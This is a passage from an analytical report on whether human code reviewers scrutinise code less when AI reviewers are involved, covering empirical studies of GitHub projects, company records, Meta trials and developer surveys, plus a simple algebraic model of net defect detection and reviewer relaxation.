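Copilot could produce the whole increase by reviewing a small share of pull requests. The researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, so the 14% increase applies to the number of comments plus one. For a typical maintainer in the data, this is a rise from about 1.2 comments per pull request to about 1.5. GitHub puts Copilot's average at about 5.1 comments per review. Copilot could add the extra 0.3 by reviewing 6% of pull requests at that rate, or 15% at two comments per review.

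In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied review comments in popular projects that receive both human-written and AI-written pull requests. AI agents wrote 56% of the comments on the human-written pull requests and 72% of those on the AI-written ones.

The 14% increase is therefore not evidence that people reviewed more carefully. If Copilot added more than 0.3 comments per pull request, people wrote fewer than before. Even if human comments increased, the extra ones could be pull request authors' replies to Copilot.

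### More submissions, but smaller ones

For a typical maintainer, reviewing 10% more pull requests means about one extra every four months. This increase does not show whether review coverage rose or fell, because the study does not report how many pull requests nobody reviewed. During the study period, Copilot's approval could not yet count towards the number of approvals a project required.

Submissions from people rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%. Most of these bots are simple programs that follow fixed rules to do tasks such as checking whether a project's dependencies are up to date. Accounts that Xu and colleagues could identify as AI coding agents wrote only 1.7% of all pull requests.

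Human submissions also became smaller, with 14% fewer added lines, 34% fewer changed files and 16% fewer commits (the saved steps that make up a change). Bot submissions became slightly larger, with about 4% more added lines. These sizes are somewhat uncertain because the paper gives an average for every maintainer in every month without explaining how months with no submissions were handled.

If human submissions did shrink, human reviewers could scrutinize them better without trying harder, since a reviewer can keep all of a small change in mind. Smaller submissions would also make comment counts and review times harder to compare, because a short change needs fewer comments and less time.

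### Faster merging

To study how quickly projects merged changes, Xu and colleagues estimated hazard ratios, which compare how likely two kinds of pull request are to merge at a given moment if they are still open. Human-written pull requests that Copilot had reviewed had a ratio of 1.042, meaning they were 4.2% more likely to merge at any moment than pull requests Copilot had not reviewed. For bot-written pull requests, the ratio was 0.785, meaning those Copilot had reviewed were 21.5% less likely to merge.

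In a second model, which did not separate human authors from bots, Copilot-reviewed pull requests of average size were 15.7% more likely to merge at any given moment. That advantage shrank by about 2% each time the number of added lines doubled.

These results come from comparing pull requests within the same project, adjusted for the month, not from the before-and-after comparison. Somebody chose which pull requests Copilot would review, and if people tended to request it for changes that were nearly ready, those changes would merge sooner regardless of Copilot's effect.

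The result for bots is even harder to interpret. The comparison group contains all pull requests that Copilot had not reviewed, including those from people, and bot-written changes might merge more slowly than human-written ones even without Copilot. The bot-written changes that Copilot reviewed were probably also unusual, because Copilot could not review them through automatic requests until August 2026, according to GitHub (2026).

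Faster merging also doesn't show whether human scrutiny rose or fell. Copilot may have caught simple faults early, leaving the maintainer with a better change to approve, or the maintainer may have seen Copilot's review and skimmed the code. Xu and colleagues treat successful merging as a rough sign of quality, but careless reviewers also merge more changes. They did not count defects, so their data can't show whether net detection rose.

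### What happened with simpler bots

Projects on GitHub had automated help with review long before Copilot. In *Quality Gatekeepers*, Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2021) studied 1,194 projects that had adopted a bot to report code coverage, the share of a project's code that its automated tests run. The bot comments when a change lowers that share, but it doesn't judge the quality of the code.

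The researchers followed each project for a year before and a year after adoption, leaving out the 30 days around it. They looked for a jump at adoption and a change in the trend afterwards, which they call a regression discontinuity design. Merged pull requests jumped by about 10%, and those closed without merging fell by about 15%. Both trends then continued slightly faster than before.

Comments on merged pull requests rose by about 2% at first and then fell by about 0.2% a month. At that pace, they would take roughly a year to return to where the earlier trend would have put them. Wessel and colleagues summarise this as less communication, but the study gives better evidence for more merging than for less discussion. It also had no comparison group of projects without a bot, so other changes that projects tended to make at the same time could have contributed to the results.

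The researchers asked 12 developers to explain the results. One recalled a maintainer who used to post the same comment about missing tests repeatedly, and no longer had to once the bot did it. Another thought the bots were handling much of the routine discussion, but worried about becoming too dependent on them, "in the sense you trust them too much." Unlike the first explanation, the second may well involve a loss of scrutiny, but both would lead to fewer comments.

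### When an AI writes the code

Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who made 11,429 reviews of AI-written code over seven months. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose steadily from 27.9% to 42.4%. Requests for changes halved from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

Not everyone followed this pattern. From the first half of their reviews to the second, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

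Yu and colleagues favour habituation partly because the reviewers who began approving more also commented less. Those whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate was stable wrote about as many as before. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved.

The researchers checked whether people had become more lenient towards everyone. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI-written ones rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This makes general leniency unlikely. The pattern fits two explanations equally well: reviewers got used to AI-written code, or the AI agents, which received updates during the study, improved.

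They also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which suggests that steadily improving agents are not the whole explanation. But each person's experience grows as the months pass, and half of the reviewers had done no more than about 17 reviews, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, which would have improved their own pull requests even if the agent had not improved.

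Other studies give a less worrying picture of how people treat AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in about 30% of both AI-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects. But about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. These instructions count as participation, but someone can write "fix the failing test" without examining the code.

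### Fewer comments per thousand lines

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers a longer period. It mainly proposes that independent auditors question AI researchers about their own work to check that people still understand what they are building. To support this proposal, the researchers measured code review in 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026, and excluded comments by bots and AI reviewers.

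In early 2024, people wrote 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines in the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.82 (46% of the earlier rate) for pull requests with no traceable use of AI and 1.44 (36%) for those with it. The decline was similar in the 332 repositories that were active throughout.

The published monthly figures also make it possible to work out averages per pull request. These exclude the accounts that submit very large numbers of pull requests by automation:

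| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no traceable AI | June 2026, traceable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Changed lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Comments per pull request fell by about a quarter, and comments per line fell much more. Where there was no traceable AI, nearly two-thirds of the fall in comments per line came from larger changes, and the rest came from fewer comments on each pull request.

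Even if larger changes are the explanation, a reviewer who writes the same number of comments on twice as much code may well be examining each line less closely. The line count includes software-generated files and code copied from other projects, which reviewers often have little reason to read line by line, so this matters less if those make up much of the increase.

The pull requests without traceable AI are also an imperfect comparison group. AI tools often leave no mark in a project's history, so some of these pull requests contain AI-written code too.

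### Could AI reviewers have caused the decline?

AI reviewers became common on GitHub during the same period. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found fewer than 100 AI-written pull requests with an AI review in the first quarter of 2025 and more than 80,000 in the third. When an AI reviewer has already pointed out a missing test, a person has no reason to repeat the comment, so the number of human comments could fall even if people read just as carefully. It could also fall because people relied on the AI and read less.

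The studies of habituation and of AI research repositories cannot test either possibility, because neither study compares human reviews with and without an AI reviewer. Data from Duma and colleagues are slightly more relevant. Of the human-written pull requests in their sample, 35% had reviews only from AI agents, 31% had some visible human review and 35% had no recorded review. Nobody knows how many in the first group would have had a human reviewer without the AI. Some maintainers may also have read the code without leaving a comment.

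Better code could explain much of the rise in approvals, but it explains the fall in comments per line less well, because that fall also affected code with no traceable AI use. Testing this explanation would require counting defects found after merging, which neither study did. Larger changes are a major factor in the AI research repositories but not in the habituation study, where the typical size of a pull request stayed about the same.

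A growing backlog could have affected both. In the AI research repositories, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183% in just over two years. Among the reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed, the median response time rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, which suggests a longer queue of pull requests. However, reviews after a longer wait were not significantly more likely to be approvals, so the evidence that the queue itself made reviewers lenient is weak.

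A backlog makes human reviewers hurry and also pushes teams towards AI review, so hurried reviews and AI reviewers will tend to appear together even where the AI has no effect on how carefully people read.

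## Companies that added AI review while code output rose

A company's own records can show more about a review backlog than public GitHub data, because they cover everyone who writes and reviews its code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a mid-sized software company that told its engineers to double their output. Over the study period, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

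### A target of twice the output

The company, which the researchers do not name, runs an online platform that businesses use to support their customers. It has several hundred engineers and gives them commercial AI coding tools with no spending limits. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months. The company measured progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month.

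He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI tools and how much. Output changed little when the email went out, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

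The total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its early 2025 level.

AI review overtook human review within months of the email, and automatic approval came later. He and colleagues say only that the company began routing pull requests through AI review and automatic approval "late in the window", which ended in April 2026. Waiting times fell in early 2026, so the routing may have begun around then.

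People and AI still reviewed much of the same code. If 68% of pull requests had a human review and 84% had an AI review, at least 52% had both. Between 16% and 32% had an AI review but no human review.

### What happened to the remaining human reviews

He et al. separate human reviews with a written comment from silent approvals. The share of pull requests with a commented review fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with only a silent approval stayed around 50%.

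These shares don't show how much reviewing people did. The table below estimates that by combining the shares with the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. The figures are approximate because the shares and the volume may not start from the same months.

| | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent human approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
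| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, and the number they reviewed with comments also rose. But most of the extra reviews were approvals without comments, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The figures for individual reviewers are consistent with this. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments each month throughout the period, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

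However, the average number of human comments per pull request rose by roughly 40% after the email, even though fewer pull requests had a commented review. Reviewers may have written more on the changes they discussed. The count may also include authors replying to the AI reviewer, whose comments had become very common.

### Relaxed reviewers, a new rule or too much code

Reviewers may have relaxed because an AI was checking the code too. Managers may have changed the rules so that some code no longer needed a person. Or people may have had more code than they could review.

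The last explanation depends on review capacity, the number of changes a team's reviewers can examine properly in a given time. Suppose ten reviewers each have time for ten careful reviews a week. If 120 pull requests arrive every week, the queue grows by 20 a week. The team can spend more hours on review, spend less time on each change, or leave some changes unreviewed. Either of the last two makes a person less likely to find a given defect, and both can happen in a team that has never used an AI reviewer.

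The company's waiting times suggest that the trouble started this way. He and colleagues found that, through early 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a commented review took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the threshold peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell as more changes skipped this kind of review. If reviewers had just started reading less carefully, pull requests should have merged faster from the beginning.

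Automatic approval probably explains part of the fall in review coverage, since it removes human review regardless of how careful reviewers are. It is unclear how much of the fall it explains, because the published shares do not separate automatically approved changes from changes merged without human review for other reasons.

The new rule explains the silent approvals less well. Among pull requests that people did review, the share with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%. A rule that lets simple changes through automatically should leave people with the harder ones, which normally attract more comments.

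Managers had also changed the incentives well before they changed the approval process. The target counted merged pull requests, so reviewing a colleague's code didn't add to the reviewer's own total. A developer could therefore approve faster even without trusting the AI reviewer.

These findings don't rule out that reviewers relaxed. An extra silent approval could come from a reviewer who trusted the AI, one who was in a hurry, or a careful one who found that the AI had already made the only comment worth making. The company added AI review during the same months that code output rose, and He and colleagues had no comparison group that faced the extra code without AI review. Their strongest method compares developers who started using AI at different times, but it estimates the effect on output. The company-wide review figures only describe what happened before and after.

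Reviewers do not seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. But this comparison would not detect whether reviewers had become less careful with all code.

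*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 GitHub repositories before and after AI agents began contributing code. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Awan therefore attributes the shift to wider changes in software development, which the study does not identify. Without the comparison group, the shift could be mistaken for complacency caused by AI. The study concerns AI as an author of code, not as a reviewer.

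### Did more bad code get through?

At the company with the target, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly as human review declined. He and colleagues also found that pull request authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But they were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same amount, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than doing an unusual amount of repair work.

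Bug-fix pull requests and reversals are coarse measures of quality. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew about 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the records don't make clear whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. Reversals also miss unnoticed bugs and code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, and the data can support little more than that.

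Even if quality held up, human scrutiny may have fallen, because the AI reviewer could have caught what people no longer looked for.

### Meta's reviewers checked the AI's work

Two randomised trials at Meta in late 2024 had a quite different result. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that acts after a human reviewer has asked for a change. The AI, GPT-4o in these trials, writes code to make that change, and the code's author can accept it. The AI does not look for defects itself.

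In the first trial, reviewers saw the AI's fixes under their own comments. In the second, they had to click to see the fixes. Each trial had a control group with no AI fixes.

| Change relative to control group | Fixes shown | Fixes folded away |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewers spent viewing the change | +6.7% | +1.2% |
| Time waiting for review or in review | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Total time from submission to closing | +3.0% | +0.3% |

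Only the first two increases in the "fixes shown" column are statistically significant. Engineers told the researchers that they felt compelled to read and vet any AI fix before accepting a change. Reviews took longer when the tool displayed more fixes, even if nobody accepted or rejected them. In both trials, code authors accepted the fixes for just under 11% of the comments that called for a code change, so folding the fixes away did them little harm.

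Maddila and colleagues conclude that collapsing the fixes solved the problem. It probably helped, but the second trial was too imprecise to show that the delay had gone. Based on the trial's p-value, the true change in viewing time could plausibly be anything from a 4% fall to a 7% rise.

The researchers all worked at Meta, but they had little reason to exaggerate a drawback of their own tool. The trials are also much better evidence of cause and effect than the company records, because Meta randomly chose who would see the fixes.

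The reviewers did not treat the AI as a reason to do less. However, as in Tufano's experiment, their review time included checking the AI's output, and nobody measured how many defects Meta's reviewers found. The trials show that AI output can create work for a conscientious reviewer, but they don't show how it affects the rest of the review.

Reviewers may also find it harder to keep feeling responsible for every piece of AI output when there is a lot of it. At the company with the target, AI reviewers and other review bots wrote about half of all comments. Reviewers who checked each bot comment as carefully as Meta's engineers did would have had even less time to review the code.

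Maddila and colleagues wrote that engineers at Meta could not skip code review, but Meta has since changed that rule for some code. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), a newsletter from DX, which sells tools for measuring developer productivity, reports that over a year the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% and the amount of code in each change roughly doubled. Meta then introduced a system called RADAR, which automatically reviews low- and medium-risk changes and sends riskier ones to people. RADAR had merged more than 331,000 changes by the time of the newsletter, and developers reversed these about a third as often as other changes. That is not a fair comparison with human review, because RADAR accepts only changes it rates as lower-risk.

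With a system like RADAR, review coverage falls because someone has decided which changes need human review. Reviewers might even check the remaining changes more carefully, since they would have more time for each.

### Firms where review became slower

The company that doubled its output may be unusual. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied hundreds of firms and found that review generally became slower and involved more comments after the firms adopted AI coding agents.

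Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard, used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million events, including code changes, completed tasks and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Jellyfish checked the manuscript for confidential information but not for scientific content. A Stripe fellowship, a Harvard programme and Schmidt Sciences funded the research.

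Chen and Stratton used the same general method as the study of Copilot's reviewer in open-source projects, comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times. A firm usually needs security and legal approval before buying such a tool, and often tests it on a small group first. They argue that the length of this process has little to do with how fast a firm is growing, so later adopters show roughly what would have happened to earlier ones without the tool. This is plausible, but a firm with ambitious plans might push its approvals through faster.

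In the August version, coding agents increased the number of pull requests by 23%, while the increase in completed tasks was too small to distinguish from zero. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast page, gives the new sample as 720,542 developers at 655 firms, and Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the new estimates:

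| After adopting coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |

Review labour grew almost exactly as fast as the number of lines. If these estimates are right, people spent about as much effort per line as before, which would be unlikely if many reviewers had relaxed. The match may be partly chance, since each estimate has a margin of error. Labour per pull request rose by only about 6%, which suggests that much of the extra time before approval was spent waiting rather than reading.

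According to Woodruff, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. This helps explain why firms struggle to add review capacity quickly. They can reassign developers in a week, but those developers need much longer to learn an unfamiliar system.

Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to a surge in code by approving it with little scrutiny, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He kept two sensible reservations. Firms that pay to have their engineering work analysed may be more disciplined than most, and the paper had no data on production outages, though it found no significant change in bug reports per developer.

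Review capacity could explain why these firms differ from the company with the target. Pull requests at these firms rose by about a third, which they could absorb by moving people from coding to review. At the company with the target, pull requests more than tripled, and developers did more reviewing but not nearly enough to keep up. That company also rewarded merged pull requests, so incentives may explain some of the difference.

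The Harvard estimates are less informative about AI reviewers because they measure what changed when firms adopted agents that write code. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms had also adopted AI review tools and that people still did most of the reviewing, but these figures do not show how the same people would have reviewed without an AI reviewer. More comments might mean people looked harder, the code was worse, or both.

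### What developers report

In July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues asked developers at a large software company about the same pressures. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Of the people they emailed, about 9% responded.

Developers who said that keeping up with reviews was difficult outnumbered those who disagreed by 3.4 to 1. Since AI-assisted coding began, 56% said it had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Newman and colleagues measured whether and how often developers used AI for review themselves, and whether and how often they saw AI comments on the code they reviewed. None of these four measures was associated with less difficulty keeping up.

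This does not show that AI review fails to save time, because heavy workloads seem to have driven people to adopt it. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, which left very little room for comparison. And 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster, which can be true even if the queue keeps growing.

In the survey, 46% said they often worried about their own review after relying on AI, which is the survey's most direct evidence on whether reviewers relax. Newman and colleagues asked this only of the roughly 1,000 respondents, out of 2,590, who answered questions on AI use. Respondents offered strategies for most of the problems they had with AI review, but none for overreliance.

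In another group, whose question did not mention relying on AI, 35% said that at least half the time they had not reviewed as thoroughly as they wanted. When asked how this had changed since AI-assisted coding began, 47% said it happened more often and 19% said less often. Developers also reported more pressure to review quickly, larger pull requests and less patience for review. Tired, rushed reviewers may well rely on the AI more, so the worry about overreliance could be partly a result of having too much to review.

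A smaller survey by the technology publisher LeadDev found similar complaints. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI reviewer and so had an interest in showing that review is a bottleneck. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 45% of the 377 engineers and managers surveyed named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. More said review had slowed since they adopted AI (38%) than said it had sped up (25%). Most respondents (82%) said developers still reviewed most or all AI-written code by hand, but 58% said reviewers understood the intent of a change without understanding every detail.

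The company records and the Harvard data both support the reports of more code and longer waits. Public projects show signs of the same strain. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that bots already review some AI agents' pull requests more often than people do. The evidence on thoroughness is mixed. The share of pull requests with a commented review fell at the company that doubled its output, while comments per change rose at the average Harvard firm.

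No one has yet measured the overreliance that people worry about, and few companies collect even basic figures on missed defects. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracked the defects that reached production, and 24% said it tracked nothing about code review.

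## How to calculate the change in human scrutiny

A team may know how many defects its reviewers catch with and without an AI reviewer. Those two totals don't show whether the reviewers relaxed. Some simple algebra explains why, using four quantities that each run from 0 to 1:

- **h₀** is the unaided detection rate, the share of defects that people find with no AI reviewer.
- **a** is the share of defects that the AI reviewer finds.
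- **k** is the share of the AI's correct findings that the human keeps.
- **r** is the residual detection rate, the share of the AI's misses that the human finds.

Out of 100 defects, the AI finds 100a, and 100ak of those survive the human's editing. The AI misses the other 100(1 − a), and the human finds a share r of them. Therefore

net detection = ak + (1 − a)r

In the first example, the AI found 70 of the 100 seeded defects. The humans kept all 70 findings and found 40% of the remaining 30 defects, so net detection was 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. The formula leaves out false alarms and the time people spend.

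### The break-even point

The human and the AI together do worse than the human alone if net detection is below h₀. Solving for r gives the point where the two are equal:

break-even r = (h₀ − ak) / (1 − a)

Suppose people find 60% of defects on their own. If they add a weak AI that finds 10%, they must still find 56% of the defects it misses to keep the total at 60%, so they can hardly relax. With an AI that finds 40%, they need to find only 33% of the rest. With one that finds 60% or more, the total cannot fall below 60% as long as they keep all its correct findings. But if they dismiss half the correct findings of an AI that finds 70%, they must find 83% of the defects it misses to reach 60%.

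Swain and Guttmann (1980) made a similar argument in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. They rejected the belief that operators become so careless when they expect a check that a plant would be safer without one. They assumed that a typical checker misses 10% of errors. At that rate, the operator would have to make ten times as many errors before the check did more harm than good, and Swain and Guttmann knew of no such case.

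### What counts as relaxing

To measure relaxation, we need a fifth quantity, m, which is the share of the AI's misses that the same people would find if they had no AI. Then

relaxation = m − r

In the first example, people would have found 15 of the 30 defects that the AI missed if they had worked without it, but they found only 12 with it. They relaxed by 15/30 − 12/30 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. By the same measure, the readers in Taib's mammography experiment relaxed by 32 percentage points.

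This definition covers any fall in detection, whether people tried less hard, spent their time on the flagged lines or stopped expecting to find anything. If the AI's misses are harder to detect, using h₀ in place of m would also count that extra difficulty as relaxation.

### One result, several explanations

In the experiment with professional developers, h₀ was 0.50, a was 0.42 for GPT-4, and net detection with GPT-4's reviews was again 0.50. If developers kept every correct finding (k = 1), then

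r = (0.50 − 0.42) / 0.58 = 0.14

If GPT-4's misses were no harder to find than the other defects, developers who stayed as careful as before would have found half of them, and net detection would have been 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.71. None of the expected 21-point gain appeared, so Evans's f would be −1. Under the same assumption, the developers' detection rate for GPT-4's misses fell by 36 points because they relaxed.

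But suppose GPT-4 found only defects that the developers would have found anyway. Then the 50 they found unaided would consist of the 42 that GPT-4 found and 8 others. With GPT-4's review, they again found those 8, so they didn't relax at all.

The table shows these two explanations and two others. In every row, developers find 50 of 100 defects both with and without the AI.

| Overlap between developers and AI | AI's 42 finds that developers would find alone | AI's 58 misses that developers would find alone | AI's 58 misses found with the AI present | Relaxation |
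|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 8 | 72 points |
| What chance would produce | 21 | 29 | 8 | 36 points |
| Some defects are hard for both | 29 | 21 | 8 | 22 points |
| As much as possible | 42 | 8 | 8 | 0 points |

The third row is probably the most realistic kind of case, though its numbers are invented. Half the defects are easy, and developers find 80% of them while the AI finds 70%. The other half are hard, and developers find 20% while the AI finds 14%. These rates average out to the experiment's 50% and 42%. Most of the defects the AI misses are hard, so careful developers would find only 36% of them. Net detection would then be 63%, well below 71%, even though developers had not relaxed.

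To predict how well two software fault detection methods will work together, researchers need to know the dependence between them as well as how well each works alone. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed this in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*.

The estimate of r is rough because the formula needs means, and both 50% figures are medians. The programs had between one and seven seeded defects each. The Java maze generator had only one, so a review of it could score only 0% or 100%. Each percentage point of error in net detection changes r by 0.017. For example, r would be 0.05 if the mean with GPT-4's review was 45%, and 0.22 if it was 55%.

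The assumption that k = 1 matters less. If developers kept GPT-4's correct comments at the same rate as its comments overall (81% to 89%), r would be between 0.22 and 0.28. The actual rate for correct comments was probably higher, since developers who received the complete list of defects kept nearly all of it.

Chance matters more, because the experiment's confidence interval for net detection runs from roughly 33% to 67%, which would put r anywhere from 0 to 0.43. Even 67% is below the 71% expected from careful developers and an AI whose misses are no harder to find than other defects. This suggests relaxation, overlap or both, but the evidence is weak because the interval is probably too narrow.

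### What defect-level data can add

Researchers can separate relaxation from overlap if they record which defects the AI missed and how often people found each one with and without the AI. Comparing the two rates for only those defects gives m and r directly.

Tufano and colleagues scored every seeded defect separately and published their data, so someone could make this comparison. One GPT-4 review, of a Python stopwatch program with four seeded defects, reported no issues. Any difference between developers who saw that review and those who saw no review can't come from overlap. But only about two developers in each condition reviewed each program, so this case alone would prove little. Across all the programs, each group had roughly 56 chances to find a defect that GPT-4 had missed. That might be enough to distinguish the second row of the table from the last, but probably not the rows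 in between from one another.

A study can also measure overlap and work out m from it. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) defines overlap as the share of the issues found by human reviewers that the AI also found independently. If q is that share for people working without the AI, then

m = h₀(1 − q) / (1 − a)

In the third row of the table, q is 29.4 out of 50, or 0.59, which gives m = 0.36.

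This calculation requires researchers to know about defects that nobody found. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compared people with two AI tools at finding usability defects in software. Together, the tools found 33 of the inspectors' 72 defects and another 55 that no inspector had seen. The inspectors found all 39 defects that the tools missed, but this does not show that m is 1, because the list includes only defects that someone found. Researchers can avoid this problem by seeding defects.

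The human reviews must also come from people working at their usual level of effort, because reviews from people who have already relaxed will make the overlap between human and AI findings look smaller than it is. In *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 82% of the AI's findings were new where people had left three comments or fewer, while 52% matched a human finding where people had left ten or more.

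### Dependence between two checkers

Nuclear engineers have a standard way to estimate the chance that a second checker misses what the first one missed. It comes from the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). The engineer starts with u, the second checker's usual miss rate, and raises it according to how closely the two checks are connected. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the method's five formulas into one:

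chance that the second checker also misses = d + (1 − d)u

Here d is the degree of dependence. The table shows the formulas' results for a checker who usually misses 10% of faults, and then for the code-review figures, where GPT-4 is the first checker and the second is a developer who usually misses 50% of faults.

| Dependence | d | Formula | Second checker's miss rate if u = 0.1 | Net detection in the code-review case |
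|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | u | 10% | 71% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19u)/20 | 14.5% | 70% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6u)/7 | 23% | 67% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + u)/2 | 55% | 57% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 42% |

If the first checker also misses 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both checkers when the checks are independent, and 5.5% do when dependence is high. The 50% observed in the code-review experiment lies between high and complete dependence, with d at about 0.72.

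This number does not show whether anyone relaxed. Swain and Guttmann recognised that one task can directly affect the next and that a shared cause such as stress can affect both, but they saw little practical use in the distinction. An engineer who only wants the chance that both checks fail can ignore it. The distinction is essential for finding out whether reviewers relax, because relaxation is a direct effect of the first check, while a defect that is hard for everyone is a shared cause.

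In an experiment described in the handbook, electronics inspectors found 45% of defects at the first inspection and about another 15% at each of the next two. The second inspection therefore found about 27% of the remaining defects, which gives d = 0.39. Perhaps the later inspectors were less careful, but the first inspection may also have removed the easy defects.

A second check sometimes adds almost no scrutiny. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up how tightly a part should be fastened and then watch the assembler do it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler for the correct figure, and the assembler watched the inspector's face instead of the meter while tightening the part. An analyst who assumed a normal check would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

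The values of d are judgments. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them, yet engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated d from students operating a simulated nuclear plant and got values from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate is based on only one or two trials in which both actions failed.

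### From one review to many

Some changes never reach a human reviewer. Let c be review coverage, and suppose that the AI reviews everything and authors respond to its comments in the same way whether or not another person reviews the change. Then

net detection = ak + c(1 − a)r

At the company that told its engineers to double their output, coverage fell from 89% to 68%. If its reviewers had always found half of the AI's misses in the changes they reviewed, the share they found across all changes would have fallen from 44.5% to 34%, without anyone reading less carefully.

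This calculation assumes that reviewed and unreviewed changes are equally likely to contain defects the AI misses. A team that skips only simple changes loses less than the formula suggests, and one that skips large changes because nobody has time for them loses more.

### When it makes sense to relax

Suppose an AI reviewer finds 90% of defects. Human reviewers, who used to find 50%, now act on everything the AI reports but stop looking for other defects, so k = 1 and r = 0. Net detection rises from 50% to 90%. It would have risen to 95% if they had kept looking and found half of the defects the AI missed.

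Whether the extra 5 points are worth the effort depends on how much reviewing time they take. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 100 defects, and a careful review takes half an hour. Without the AI, people spend 500 hours finding 50 defects, or 10 hours for each. With the AI, they spend the same 500 hours finding only 5 more, or 100 hours for each. Unless a missed defect would cause the team more than 100 hours of work, most of that time is better spent on something else.

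In the English mammography trial, computer assistance reduced human work with almost no loss in cancer detection. *A method for exploratory repeated-measures analysis applied to a breast-cancer screening study* (2012) reports that, of the 227 women whose cancers the trial detected, two readers recalled 199 and one reader with computer assistance recalled 198.

A team can have people review only some changes. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) estimates, for each medical case, how likely doctors are to be wrong and how likely an algorithm is to be wrong. A hospital could use such estimates to send doctors the cases where they would help most. Without correction, the algorithm's confidence did not reliably predict its errors, so a code reviewer should be wary of skipping a change just because the AI reports high confidence.

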